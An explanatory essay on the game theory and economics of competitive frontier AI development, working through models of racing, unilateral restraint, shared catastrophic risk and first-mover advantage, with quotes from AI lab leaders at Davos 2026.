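# The cost of holding back alone in competitive AI development

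## What it means for one actor to hold back, and what that costs

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers or labs, train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Leaders of several of them have warned that the technology poses grave risks and would like it to arrive more slowly, yet each company carries on. One explanation is that a company loses a good deal through unilateral restraint and changes the overall pace very little. Unilateral restraint means slowing, pausing or leaving without any assurance that others will do the same. An investor considering whether to withhold money from such a company faces a similar calculation. Economists call these situations collective action problems. Each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all of them end up worse off than if they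 had acted together.

The statements that writers on the subject now cite most come from the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. On 20 January, Hassabis shared a stage with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (Digital Watch, *The Day After AGI*, 2026), and said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination. Amodei, who thought human-level AI might be one or two years off, wished that he had the five to ten years of Hassabis's forecast. When the moderator told him that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries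 were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. That quotation appears in both the World Economic Forum's published transcript and the one in Gee (2026), *Letters #314/315*.

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* quotes Amodei endorsing a slowdown at Davos: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with the same quotation. But the Forum's transcript, produced by speech-recognition software, attributes the words to Hassabis, who was answering a hope that progress might take a little longer. Going by that transcript, only Hassabis clearly accepted the hypothetical of a pause by everyone. Amodei wished for more time and gave a reason for not taking it. He went further in July, when he and more than 1,200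 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

Neither Google nor Anthropic stopped development. In September both signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop.

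### Deviation, exit and conditioning

A deviation is a change of course by one actor while all the others keep to theirs. The deviation cost is how much that actor's own payoff falls as a result. If an actor receives u(a, b) when it does a and the others do b, its deviation cost for switching to a′ is u(a, b) − u(a′, b). An arrangement in which nobody can gain by deviating is a Nash equilibrium, though it need not be good for anyone in it. Restraint is locally costly when an actor loses by holding back, given what the others are doing now. This can be true even when everyone would gain from a joint change.

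What a company loses by holding back depends on what it values, which may include more than profit. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), writing from inside OpenAI, analysed companies as if they cared only about money. They did this to study a kind of worst case, and said they did not believe it was true of real companies. A founder who dreads a catastrophe may see a pause as a smaller loss than the company's shareholders do.

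One of the two ways an actor can hold back is to exit, which means it stops taking part or stops paying entirely. A developer exits by permanently shutting down its frontier training. Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of stop, which they treat as irreversible because teams and infrastructure are expensive to rebuild. In their model, the firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, but its rival's progress reduces those earnings. An investor exits by selling its shares or sitting out the next funding round.

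Conditioning means continuing only if stated safety terms are met. A developer might go on training but commit to abandoning any system that fails a particular test. Askell and colleagues count a willingness to drop such projects, or to delay their release, as part of developing responsibly. An investor might put in half of its money now and pay the rest once an outside auditor has seen the test results. An actor that exits takes the full loss at once and has nothing more to offer or withhold. An actor that sets conditions loses little while they are met, although an investor who insists on terms can lose the deal to one who doesn't. If nobody expects the actor to act on a broken condition, setting it involves no sacrifice and has no effect. The condition Hassabis accepted in Davos depended on his rivals' conduct rather than the safety of his own systems, so it didn't require him to do anything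 as long as they kept going.

The pressure against holding back also comes through two mechanisms. A horizontal mechanism operates between actors of the same kind. If one lab keeps a better coding model off the market for six months and its rival does not, programmers who want the best tool can switch to the rival. A vertical mechanism operates between actors that depend on each other for money, computing power, labour or business. In the week of the Davos meeting, Transformer reported that Anthropic was set to raise more than $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion. If Anthropic had told those investors it planned to pause for a year, some might have asked for a lower valuation and others might have withdrawn. An investor who demanded the pause would also have risked losing its place in the round to a less demanding one.

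### Three games that two developers might be playing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, presents a model simple enough to work by hand. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The model applies equally well to two companies. Each developer chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop at a baseline pace (here, "hold back") or to accelerate by taking resources away from risk mitigation ("race"). One of them is certain to build AGI first. The winner receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, they have equal chances of winning. If only one races, the one that holds back wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either races,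 both lose c, representing the shared danger.

Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be one quarter. If both developers hold back, each expects 6. If only one races, it expects ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 − c = 8 − c, and its rival expects 4 − c. If both race, each expects 6 − c, because RAND's model subtracts the same c whether one developer races or both do. We can extend the model by letting the second racer add a further danger d, so that each developer expects 6 − c − d when both race. In RAND's model, d is zero. The table gives the first developer's payoff and then the second's.

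| What the two developers do | Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1, d = 0) | Assurance game (c = 3, d = 0) | Holding back always pays (c = 3, d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| First holds back, second races | 3, 7 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| First races, second holds back | 7, 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| Both race | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 5, although both could have had 6. In the assurance game, also called a coordination game, trust dilemma or stag hunt, the danger is larger and the best move depends on the rival. A developer gets 6 for holding back and 5 for racing if its rival holds back, but 1 for holding back and 3 for racing if its rival races. Joint restraint and joint racing are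 both Nash equilibria, so the developers can get stuck racing even though both would do better by holding back. If a second racer adds enough danger, a developer prefers to hold back even when its rival races, because it gets 1 instead of 0.

An observer who sees two developers racing, and assumes they understand their own interests, can rule out the game in which holding back is always the better choice. Both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game fit this behavior. Knowing how much a developer would lose by pausing alone does not distinguish them either. If both are racing and one then holds back alone, its payoff falls from 5 to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 3 to 1 in the assurance game, so the deviation cost is 2 in each. The general formula for this cost is (½ − x)(A − B) − d. It does not include the shared danger c, because the rival's racing creates that danger whether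 or not the developer holds back.

Asking executives whether they would like everyone to slow down doesn't help either. In both games they would sincerely say yes, because 6 is better than 5 and better than 3. It is more useful to ask whether a developer that was sure its rivals had stopped would stay stopped or take the lead. Chang came close to asking Hassabis this, but a person can advocate a joint pause and still be tempted to break it.

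The two games need different remedies. Promises are worthless in the prisoner's dilemma because each developer gains by breaking its own, so somebody has to change the payoffs. With the numbers above, a penalty of 1.5 on racing reduces the payoff from racing against a restrained rival to 5.5. That is less than the 6 from holding back, so the game becomes an assurance game. A penalty of more than 2 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, no penalty is needed if each side is confident enough that the other will hold back. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back yields 6q + (1 − q) on average and racing yields 5q + 3(1 − q), so holding back is better once q exceeds two thirds. If the loss from the shared danger is 10 instead of 3, a probability of one fifth is enough.

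Askell and colleagues had already listed five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and all five correspond to terms in this arithmetic. High trust means a high q. Shared upside is the payoff when both developers hold back, and shared downside is the payoff when both race. Low exposure means that a developer loses little by holding back alone, and low advantage means that it gains little by racing alone.

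### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

Journalists mostly describe competitive AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the label in July 2026, and Transformer had done so in January. RAND's report also has the term in its title, but Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma only while (½ − x)(A − B), the expected gain from racing against a restrained rival, is larger than c. When c is larger, they find a coordination game. Fudenberg and Koh reach the same division in a different way. They find that at low risk a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, and at high risk it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops.

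Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that states could find a moratorium on superintelligence to be in their own interest. In their model, a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of researchers, and the two states need not be equally capable. The model produces four situations. In "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both states race. "Trust" is the assurance game. In "Safe Harmony", both pause because they fear catastrophe more than they value any gain from racing. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race, a situation missing from the table above because the players there are equals. Preemption is most likely when the two states are close in capability.

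The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper concedes that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present. Its case that this room is growing rests partly on opinion polls and open letters, which are evidence of worry among the public and researchers but only indirect evidence of what a government or a board would choose.

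The disagreement depends on how large the shared danger seems to the decision-maker compared with the prize, and that depends on what the decision-maker counts as a loss. Fudenberg and Koh set a firm's payoff to zero after a disaster, so the firm can lose no more than its own stake. In the example used here, racing against a restrained rival is worth 8 if nothing goes wrong and joint restraint is worth 6, so a firm that counts only its stake prefers to join a pause when it puts the chance of disaster above 25 percent. A person who also counts everyone else's deaths, and counts a disaster as a loss of 200 on the same scale, prefers to join at anything above 1 percent. The chief executive and the shareholders of one company could therefore agree about every technical fact and still have different incentives.

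Money earned during development strengthens the incentive to race. In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, development takes many rounds and both sides collect returns while they wait. Suppose that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given round and that each developer keeps to its choice until then. On average, nine rounds pass before the round in which AGI arrives. In the assurance game, a developer that races against a restrained rival gets 5 at the end instead of 6. If racing earns it just 0.12 more per round than holding back would, it gains 1.08 over nine rounds, which more than offsets the loss of 1 and makes racing tempting again.

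For a commercial lab, the sign of that difference is hardly in doubt. Amodei told the Davos audience that revenue rises with model capability, and that Anthropic's had grown from $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025, according to Gee's transcript. He was raising funds at the time and had a strong incentive to emphasize the link, but its direction is plausible. A developer could therefore be in an assurance game over the catastrophe and a prisoner's dilemma over next year's sales.

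Amodei told the same audience that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining contest would be between him and Hassabis, and that he was very confident the two could work it out. In effect, he was claiming that the American labs are in an assurance game with one another and that the obstacle is abroad, but nobody has tested this. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were less hopeful. According to Axios' summary, they said no single lab could ease off because of "intense competitive pressure".

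### Three claims that can fail separately

The argument that developers are trapped requires three conditions: holding back alone must leave a developer worse off, it must have little effect on the total, and the participants must be better off holding back together than racing.

Holding back alone has a cost only if there is a prize for coming first, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be one. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are clear. Some scholars of business argue that these advantages often outweigh those of the pioneer. In the RAND arithmetic, the cost of holding back alone disappears when B equals A. Roussel and colleagues find that a developer with a long lead may also be able to pause without losing its place. If holding back has no cost and developers still race, something else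 must explain their conduct, perhaps a belief that the danger is small.

Whether one developer's restraint changes the total danger depends on d, the danger that one more racer adds, and on how rivals respond. In RAND's model, d is zero by assumption, so the model is not evidence that pausing alone is futile. In Gan's illustrative model of three labs, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, but more than nothing. A company could lose a lot by pausing and still remove a good deal of danger, most of it to people who own no part of the company. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the danger that a lab's speed adds but that others bear. Where it is large, a pause that hurts the developer may benefit everyone else, so the developer's loss does not settle whether it ought to pause.

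Joint restraint is better for both developers in the table because they are assumed to be equals. If one developer instead had an 80 percent chance of winning a race, and a joint pause would let its rival draw level, the leader's choice would depend on the shared danger. With the danger at 1, racing is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 7.4 to the leader and the pause is worth 6, so it would refuse to pause. With the danger at 3, racing is worth 5.4, so it would accept.

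Delay does not always reduce the danger, either. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger system from the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, which accumulates each month. If all the danger came from use, and a slower pace added nothing to what was known about safety at each stage, slowing down would only prolong the exposure. A developer that expects a joint pause to leave it worse off, for either reason, keeps going because it prefers to, not because it is trapped. It can still tell an interviewer that it would stop if everyone else did, as long as it expects that they won't.

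## Why a developer that slows down expects to lose ground to rivals

Much of the formal work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each team has a capability, which is how fast it could develop a powerful AI without precautions, and decides how much of that speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and a careless winner is more likely to cause a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team would mind a rival's victory compared with a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and describes a spiral in which a firm cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. The pressure eases when capability affects who wins much more than caution does, because safety then slows a firm only slightly.

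Armstrong and his co-authors asked how careful a racing team would be. Gan instead holds safety effort constant and lets each lab choose its pace, which more directly addresses what a lab loses by slowing down.

### Research, arrival dates and a shared danger

In Gan's model, three labs each divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research, which trains stronger models. Safety always gets 5 percent, each lab chooses a fixed share, x, for capability research, and customers get the rest. The takeoff period, as Gan calls it, runs from when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If labs put half their computing power into capability research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project,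 a forecasting group, rather than from measurement.

A lab that cuts its research arrives later, but by less than one might expect. Its computing power doubles every six months regardless, so a slower lab has more of it at each stage of development. Research also has diminishing returns, since four times the computing power only doubles the speed. With Gan's numbers, the arrival time T, in months, satisfies

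2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x).

At a research share of 50 percent, the right-hand side is 2.83, which gives 18 months. At 25 percent, it is 3.59, which gives 22.1 months. A lab that halves its research share therefore finishes about four months later.

Those months are valuable because safety research continues during them and makes every later stage less dangerous. In the calibration, one more year of research reduces the hazard at later stages to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. (The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet.) But a slower lab also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer, which adds hazard. Gan defines the "value of a month", V, as the net fall in total hazard from one more month of delay. Total hazard is the sum of the monthly rates over the takeoff period, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75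 percent chance of catastrophe. When all three labs race, the knowledge gained in an extra month lowers the total by about 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026, so V is a little over 8 percent a month.

Each of the three labs trains its own systems and, if all go at the same pace, contributes a third of the industry's risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out what all three stood to gain. A lab that slows down alone therefore bears the whole delay but reduces only its own third of the risk.

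### The prize for arriving early

If no catastrophe happens, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Gan sets the prize at three times B. The chance that lab n wins depends on its arrival time T_n and on everyone else's:

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / (e^(−κT_1) + e^(−κT_2) + e^(−κT_3)).

Economists call this a logit contest. Only the gaps between arrival dates matter, so if all three labs arrived a month earlier, their chances would stay the same. κ (kappa) measures how strongly the market rewards a lead. At zero, every lab has an equal chance of winning regardless of when it arrives, and at very high values the first to arrive is almost certain to win. Gan uses 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared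 with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

There are several reasons to expect a lead to help. *AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), points out that users' prompts and corrections provide data for improving a model, which then attracts more users. A lab with better in-house models can use them to build the next generation faster. Customers who have arranged their work around one assistant find it hard to switch. Rising training costs also leave room for fewer firms. The same paper notes Hagiu and Wright's argument that the advantage from user data may be weak if rivals can get the same data, or if more data soon stops helping. These mechanisms make a positive κ plausible but don't establish its size, which Gan does not estimate from market data.

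### What a lab demands in return for one more month

Suppose that all three labs are going at the same speed and one of them considers arriving a month later. Gan measures its payoff as

(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for waiting) × (Πp + B).

A lab that waits a month loses 0.25 percent of its payoff to discounting, at the monthly rate r. It also falls slightly behind, which lowers its chance of winning the prize, p, by κ × p × (1 − p) = 0.075 × ⅓ × ⅔, or about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 3B, so the expected loss is 0.05B. That is 2.5 percent of the lab's original expected payoff of ⅓ × 3B + B = 2B, which brings the total loss to 2.75 percent.

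In return, the total hazard falls by V/N, where N is the number of labs, because only one lab has slowed down. The month is worth accepting if V/N is at least as large as the loss. Let π stand for Π/(Π + NB), the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain together, which is one half here. The loss from falling behind can then be written as κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition for a racing lab:

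V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer at once, all the labs arrive a month later, so none falls behind, and the hazard drops by the full V. As a group, the labs should accept the delay whenever V ≥ r.

Gan calls the right-hand side of each condition a hurdle. With the numbers above, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month under a common rule and 8.25 percent a month for a racing lab, or 33 times as high. The racing lab's hurdle is the sum of 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest over the prize.

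The table shows the speed labs settle at in each case. The two middle rows show cases with only one of the two pressures.

| Situation | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger that it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Each lab chooses alone, but the prize is a lottery | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
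| A common rule binds all three | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan chooses a research share of 0.06 percent, which is close to a halt, because it maximises the labs' own joint payoff. That payoff gives no weight to customers or anyone else a catastrophe would harm. On these assumptions, even labs that cared only about their own stakes would vote for a near halt if the vote bound everyone. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best share would be 7.7 percent, with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

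The pressure grows with the number of labs. The hurdle is 5.0 percent for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four, while the research share rises from 11 percent to 50 percent and then to the maximum of 95 percent. With each extra lab, every lab has another rival to beat and a smaller share of the danger to worry about. This assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, labs don't necessarily speed up as their number grows, though the overall risk still rises in Gan's calculations.

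### How much a lab loses by slowing down alone

Gan's payoff formula can also be used to calculate how much a lab loses by slowing down alone, though the paper does not report this. If one lab halves its research share to 25 percent while its rivals stay at 50, it arrives four months after them, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 27 percent. But the chance of getting through the takeoff period without a catastrophe rises from 25 to about 28 percent, so the lab's expected payoff falls by only about 1 percent.

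The lab loses much more from a near halt. If the lab alone adopts the 0.06 percent share, it arrives 51 months after its rivals and has about a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises to about 39 percent, but the lab still loses almost 30 percent of its expected payoff.

A racing lab loses little by slowing down slightly, because it has already chosen the speed that suits it best. Small changes in either direction from that speed make little difference, but losses build up as the lab moves further away. This pattern is common to models in which developers choose their pace on a continuous scale, but it doesn't appear in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player has only two choices. A lab that cannot pause alone for a year might therefore still be able to accept a month's delay.

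How much a lab expects to lose by slowing down also depends on how seriously it takes the danger. A lab that gave the danger no weight would see nothing to offset its weaker position. By the same formula, it would expect to lose about 11 percent of its payoff by halving its research and about 55 percent by nearly halting it.

### How much of the result comes from the calibration

The 7.5 percent that Gan attributes to the contest is a calculated figure that nobody has observed. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research and chooses κ to produce that split. At the resulting speed, V is 8.25 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points of that, and the contest accounts for the rest. The contest therefore makes up 94 percent of the gap between the two hurdles almost by construction, as Gan acknowledges. The fit also determines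 only the product of κ and the prize's share, so a large prize with a weak reward for speed would fit as well as a small prize with a strong one.

The exercise shows that if labs believe racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and still put half their computing power into research, impatience and indifference to other people's losses are too weak to explain that choice. Rivalry could help explain it, but a simpler possible explanation is that the labs don't believe the 75 percent figure.

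The results depend heavily on κ. If κ is halved, racing labs put 8 percent of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it is doubled, they put in the maximum, 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. These outcomes justify very different levels of concern, and no available evidence rules any of them out.

Gan also asks how much of the risk each pressure explains. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with racing. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the gap. If each lab first starts to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger demands three times as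 much safety in return for any advantage it gives up. The average over the two orders is 65 percent, which is a fairer summary than 91 percent, though neither number is a measurement.

Gan repeats the exercise with a lower chance of catastrophe at full speed, 25 percent, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for an AI takeover by 2100. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest's average share of the risk gap falls from 65 to 44 percent, so the hazard externality now explains the larger part.

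The fall to 1.7 percent does not mean that labs have become more cautious. If κ stayed at 0.075 while the danger fell, they would race harder than before. But with less danger to remove, a month of delay brings less benefit, so weaker rivalry is enough to explain why labs don't accept one. The fitted κ therefore shrinks to about 0.01, and a year's lead improves a lab's odds by only about 12 percent, where before it multiplied them by 2.5. How customers respond to a head start has no obvious connection with the chance of an AI takeover, so such a large change in κ shows that it reflects whatever the rest of the model leaves unexplained.

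Below a risk of about 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the hazard externality would push labs' research share above 50 percent even without a prize. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. The comparison is loose because the surveys did not cover a full-speed takeoff, where the danger should be greater. Still, a lab that shared the typical researcher's view might hurry even if a lead brought it no commercial advantage.

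Two simplifications in the model affect its estimate of how much a lab would lose by slowing down. Labs in the model cannot change their pace in response to each other, so a leader cannot go slowly until it sees a rival catching up. Also, nothing they earn during the takeoff period counts towards their payoff. A real lab that halved its research could use the spare computing power to serve customers, and the extra sales would make up for some of the loss. But its products would also fall behind and it might lose those customers, so the overall effect could go either way.

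The value of a month depends on safety research being effective. If it isn't, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would want to slow down. The fit also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because exposure to the most dangerous systems then matters more, and a lab could do better by getting through the period quickly.

### Racing towards an outcome that firms expect to be bad

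If a catastrophe occurs in Gan's model, a lab loses only its stake, so its payoff can never fall below zero. Other economists model catastrophes in which a firm can lose more than it could have won. They find that firms may still race, even when they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had built the technology.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread across more firms, more of it goes into speed, so AGI is more likely to be dangerous when it arrives. In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Firms in larger markets still race, although they expect AGI to be a loss even for the one that achieves it.

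Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that wins it and that every firm loses 40 in a disaster, whoever causes it. If competition is mild and the chance of disaster is 10 percent, winning is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If more competitors push the chance up to 25 percent, winning is worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5. Letting a rival win is worth −10, because the firm faces the same chance of disaster with no chance of gaining the 10. Every firm would then prefer that nobody built AGI, which would be worth 0, but each would rather win than let a rival win. Dziuda gave much the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches: since a disaster would affect firms outside the race too, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

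This reasoning assumes that winning is very valuable, that a disaster would hurt bystanders as much as participants, and that the race would go on much as before if one firm left. The last assumption is the most open to doubt. If one firm's departure let the others take more care and the chance of disaster fell from 25 to 5 percent, the firm outside would expect −2, which is slightly better than winning the more dangerous race. In the model, a race with fewer firms is safer, so the conclusion depends heavily on how much one firm's departure changes the others' behavior.

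The critical size also matters to investors in these companies. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of those resources on the danger reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make the outcome safer when there are few competitors, because firms spend some of the money on safety. An investor who withheld money from a firm in such a market would slow it down but might also make it less careful.

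### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

In what economists call a preemption game, each player wants to act just before the other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) applies this idea to two players who are both close to deploying AGI. Tan mostly has the United States and China in mind, but the same calculation applies to two companies.

Let G be the value of a working AGI, S the share of that value that the second player receives, I the cost of deploying and D the loss that a catastrophe inflicts on each player. The system is safe with probability a. The player who deploys first expects

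(1 − S)aG − (1 − a)D − I,

and the other expects

SaG − (1 − a)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − a)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is the better choice once G exceeds I/((1 − 2S)a), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose two players could each deploy an AGI system that has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Deploying first brings a benefit of 25 if the system is safe and reduces that player's payoff by 10 either way. The second player gains nothing, and a catastrophe reduces both players' payoffs by 100. Deploying first then gives an expected payoff of 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, while waiting as the other player deploys gives −20. Both players would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather deploy first than let the other do so. If a catastrophe reduced each payoff by 200 instead, the expected payoffs would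 be −30 and −40, and going first would still be better by 10.

In this example, a player wants to deploy before its rival whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in its own right only above 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the catastrophe causes a loss of 200, the upper limit rises to 62.5 while the lower limit stays at 12.5, so the region widens. (Tan's proof subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion about the width is right.) Players still deploy in exactly the same cases as before, but they now expect a loss in more of them.

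Tan's conclusion that a higher catastrophic risk does not deter the race holds for the severity of a catastrophe but not for its probability. A player collects the prize only if the system turns out to be safe, so a lower chance of safety makes going first less attractive. If the chance fell from 80 to 40 percent, the lower limit would double from 12.5 to 25. An accident that convinced both players that their systems were likely to fail could therefore hold them back, even if one that only showed them how bad a failure would be did not. Tan predicts that such "warning shots" will fail because the winner still takes everything, but this prediction leaves out the effect of a lower chance of safety.

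The cancellation also depends on Tan's assumption that if a player waits, its rival will deploy at the same moment instead, with a system that is equally likely to be safe. If the rival would take another six months, both sides would have six more months for safety research, and catastrophe would be less likely. The expected losses from deploying and waiting would then differ, and D would count in favor of waiting. Tan allows for this in a discussion of monitoring, where a leader who can verify that its rival is far from deployment can ignore the pressure and ask only whether deployment is worthwhile.

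For the same reason, the shared danger does not affect the deviation cost in the RAND model. Joint restraint can still be stable in that model because Abraham and colleagues also considered a developer whose rival was holding back. Tan responds that their analysis fits the period before a race begins, but that once a race is under way, opponents accelerate by default. This assumption about what rivals will do largely determines the result before any calculation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that people may overestimate what the winner gains.

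In Gan's model, labs respond to danger even though they share it, because each lab's own research adds to the total. Tan's model has one deployment and one chance of disaster, whichever lab goes first. It suits the final decision about whether to release a finished system, while Gan's suits the years of training beforehand, when several labs are creating danger at once and one of them can create less.

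The pressure to go first also depends on how much the second player gets. If the second player gets a quarter of the value, the lower limit rises from 12.5 to 25, and if the players share equally, neither gains anything by going first. Tan assumes the second player's share is close to zero, reasoning that the first country with AGI would dominate every field. Competition between AI companies has so far looked different. Anthropic's revenue grew a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025 in a market that OpenAI had opened up. Winner-takes-all is therefore a poor description of what a lab would lose by releasing its next model a few months late, though this growth does not show what would happen after AGI.

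Concern about safety can make the rush worse. Suppose a developer believes its system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, going first is worth an extra 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the developer, because it keeps the less careful rival from deploying. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In this example, the premium cancels out the whole downside of deploying, so the developer would want to go first however little AGI was worth. The premium also grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers who fear one most have the most reason to hurry. They only need to believe they are safer than their rivals, and both sides can believe this at once. A developer that thought its rival was safer would have an equally strong reason to hold back.

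### When it pays to let a rival go first

In each of these models, a developer that lets others go ahead gains little or nothing by it. Choi and colleagues consider what such a developer might learn by waiting. In their model, two firms each have an AI system that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or test it privately and release it later. A release reveals whether the system is safe, while private testing catches only some faults. If a released system turns out to be unsafe, the firm pays for the harm and withdraws it. Because many AI systems share the same methods, each firm can also learn something about its own system from the other's experience.

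Their formulas can be applied to the extreme case in which the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that they are unsafe, and private tests catch a fault half the time. A safe system earns 1 in each of two periods if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its owner 3. Two firms sharing the market split the earnings or costs equally, unless one entered first, in which case it keeps 60 percent of the market when the other joins.

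| What the firms do in the first period | First firm's payoff | Second firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First releases, second waits | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Both wait and test | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If one firm releases its system, the other does better by waiting. The waiting firm gets only 40 percent of the market later on, but it avoids the risk of paying for a disaster and earns more than the firm that released. If neither firm releases, however, each would gain by going first. Game theorists call this chicken, rather than a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because each firm wants the other to take the risk.

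The advantage of waiting disappears if customers are slower to switch. If the first firm keeps 80 percent of the market instead of 60, the second firm gets only 0.14 by waiting, compared with 0.25 by releasing at once, so both firms release immediately. The change from waiting to immediate release happens when the first firm keeps about 64 percent. A firm also has less reason to wait when it can learn as much from private tests as from its rival's experience. If tests are perfect and releasing early loses money on average, the firms would together do best if both waited, but a strong enough first-mover advantage makes both release early anyway. With a somewhat weaker advantage, they face an assurance game, in which each releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute that outcome to "fear of missing out".

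The advice to let someone else go first assumes that the latecomer escapes the consequences of the pioneer's mistake. In this model, only the firm that released the faulty system bears them. That is realistic for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or an agent that deletes a client's files. The assumption fails for the danger that Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and Tan have in mind, a loss of control that destroys every company's business before the latecomer can use the lesson.

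The model is also about when to release a finished system. A lab that holds a system back for six months to see how a rival's product behaves can keep its researchers and chips working on the next one, so it might gain from the wait without slowing its capability research.

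## What one developer's restraint achieves while its rivals continue

When a lab slows its capability research, it gives up some of its chance of winning the prize and makes a catastrophe less likely for everyone. Gan estimates the effect on that likelihood by holding one of the three labs to a low research share and letting the other two choose new shares in response.

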